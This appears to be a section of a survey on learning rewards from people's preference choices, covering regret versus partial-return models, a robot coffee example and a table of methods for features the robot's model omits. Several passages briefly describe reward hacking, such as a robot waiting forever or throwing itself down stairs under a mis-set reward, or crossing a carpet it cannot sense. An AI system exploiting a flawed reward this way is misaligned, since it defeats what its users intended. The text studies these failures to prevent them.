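*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people choose by regret and the computer assumes partial return, the computer learns an approximation of each action's advantage instead of its reward. The advantage is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other. Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged, as potential-based shaping does. This may explain why the usual formula often works even though it describes people badly.

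Choices between clips of equal length cannot determine the zero point. Adding 4 to every number changes both sums equally, so the choices remain just as probable. In the coffee task, the four best actions would then earn 16 in total and end the task. Waiting one stage has an advantage of −3, so it would earn 1 each time, and without discounting the robot would wait forever. If the constant is too low, the robot earns the most by ending the task as soon as possible, even by falling down the stairs.

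Knox and colleagues recommend including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 from then on. This moves the zero point closer to the right place, but not always close enough. They also suggest choosing the action with the highest learned number in each state instead of using the numbers as a reward. Adding the same constant to every number does not change that choice. The two methods gave different results in 75 of 1,080 test runs. In 73 of those, they correctly predicted the direction of the difference from whether the robot could gain points by going round in a loop.

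The outcome also depends on whether people consider a clip's starting state. Under regret, a robot that starts with coffee in hand gets no credit for having it. Marklund and colleagues use a model in which people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, without subtracting the value of its first. If a computer is programmed to treat such choices as based on partial return, it learns to reward holding coffee for its own sake, which is the mistake behind their three-state theorem. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret, in which people extrapolate from what they see without knowing how the whole environment works.

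Another solution is to show people complete runs. If both runs start in the same state, finish the task and involve no chance, partial return and regret give the same prediction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole runs for its simulated choices, but notes that this makes it harder to tell which step made one run better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead addresses the mismatch by influencing people to choose the way the computer assumes.

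Some methods collect more than a choice between clips. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people also record why they preferred a clip, and the computer learns to predict both the preference and the reason. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) treats a person's correction as better than what the robot was about to do, but not necessarily the best possible behaviour. This suits a user who grabs the robot at the edge of the carpet and pushes it roughly the right way.

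#### Language models

Chatbot developers also fit rewards to people's choices, usually between single replies, and then train the model to maximize each reply's score separately. This amounts to a discount factor of 0, which is hard to justify for a conversation if the score is a reward. Knox and colleagues point out that it makes sense if the score is an advantage, because the best action is then the one with the highest score.

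*Preference VLM* (2025) uses vision-language models, which process both images and text, to make it practical for robots to learn from preferences on a larger scale. It keeps the partial-return formula. Having a model judge the clips saves people time, but if its judgements also reflect likely later success, the computer can make the same mistake as with human choices.

### When the carpet is not on the list

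All these methods need a description of the world that can express the user's wishes. The table shows what each method assumes and what happens if the robot's model has no feature for carpet stains.

| Method | What the designer must supply | What it assumes about the person | If the model leaves out stains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | transition probabilities, training environment, suitable features | writes rewards that work well in training | no penalty for stains to be unsure about, so the robot takes the shortcut |
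| Questions about side effects | transition probabilities, list of features | understands each feature and answers truthfully | nothing seems to change, so the robot crosses without asking |
| Expectation Alignment | real transition probabilities and the user's version of them | plans perfectly in their own model and answers truthfully | the robot may ask about the place, but not if the user expected it to go there |
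| Choices between clips | clips and a form for the reward | judges clips in the way the formula assumes | the computer blames something else the rejected clips have in common |

Zhang and colleagues' robot treats unknown features on its list as forbidden, but even this most cautious rule in effect permits any feature nobody listed. The lava experiment suggests a partial remedy. The robot there had no feature for lava but still avoided it as long as the raw sensor readings looked different. A camera could help in the same way, but only if it records the floor.

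Contradictory feedback, like the penalties that the box-pushing robot received when it could not detect the rug, can reveal that the robot's model is missing a feature. The user may have made a mistake, but if the same contradiction keeps appearing, the designer should check the environment for something the robot cannot detect.
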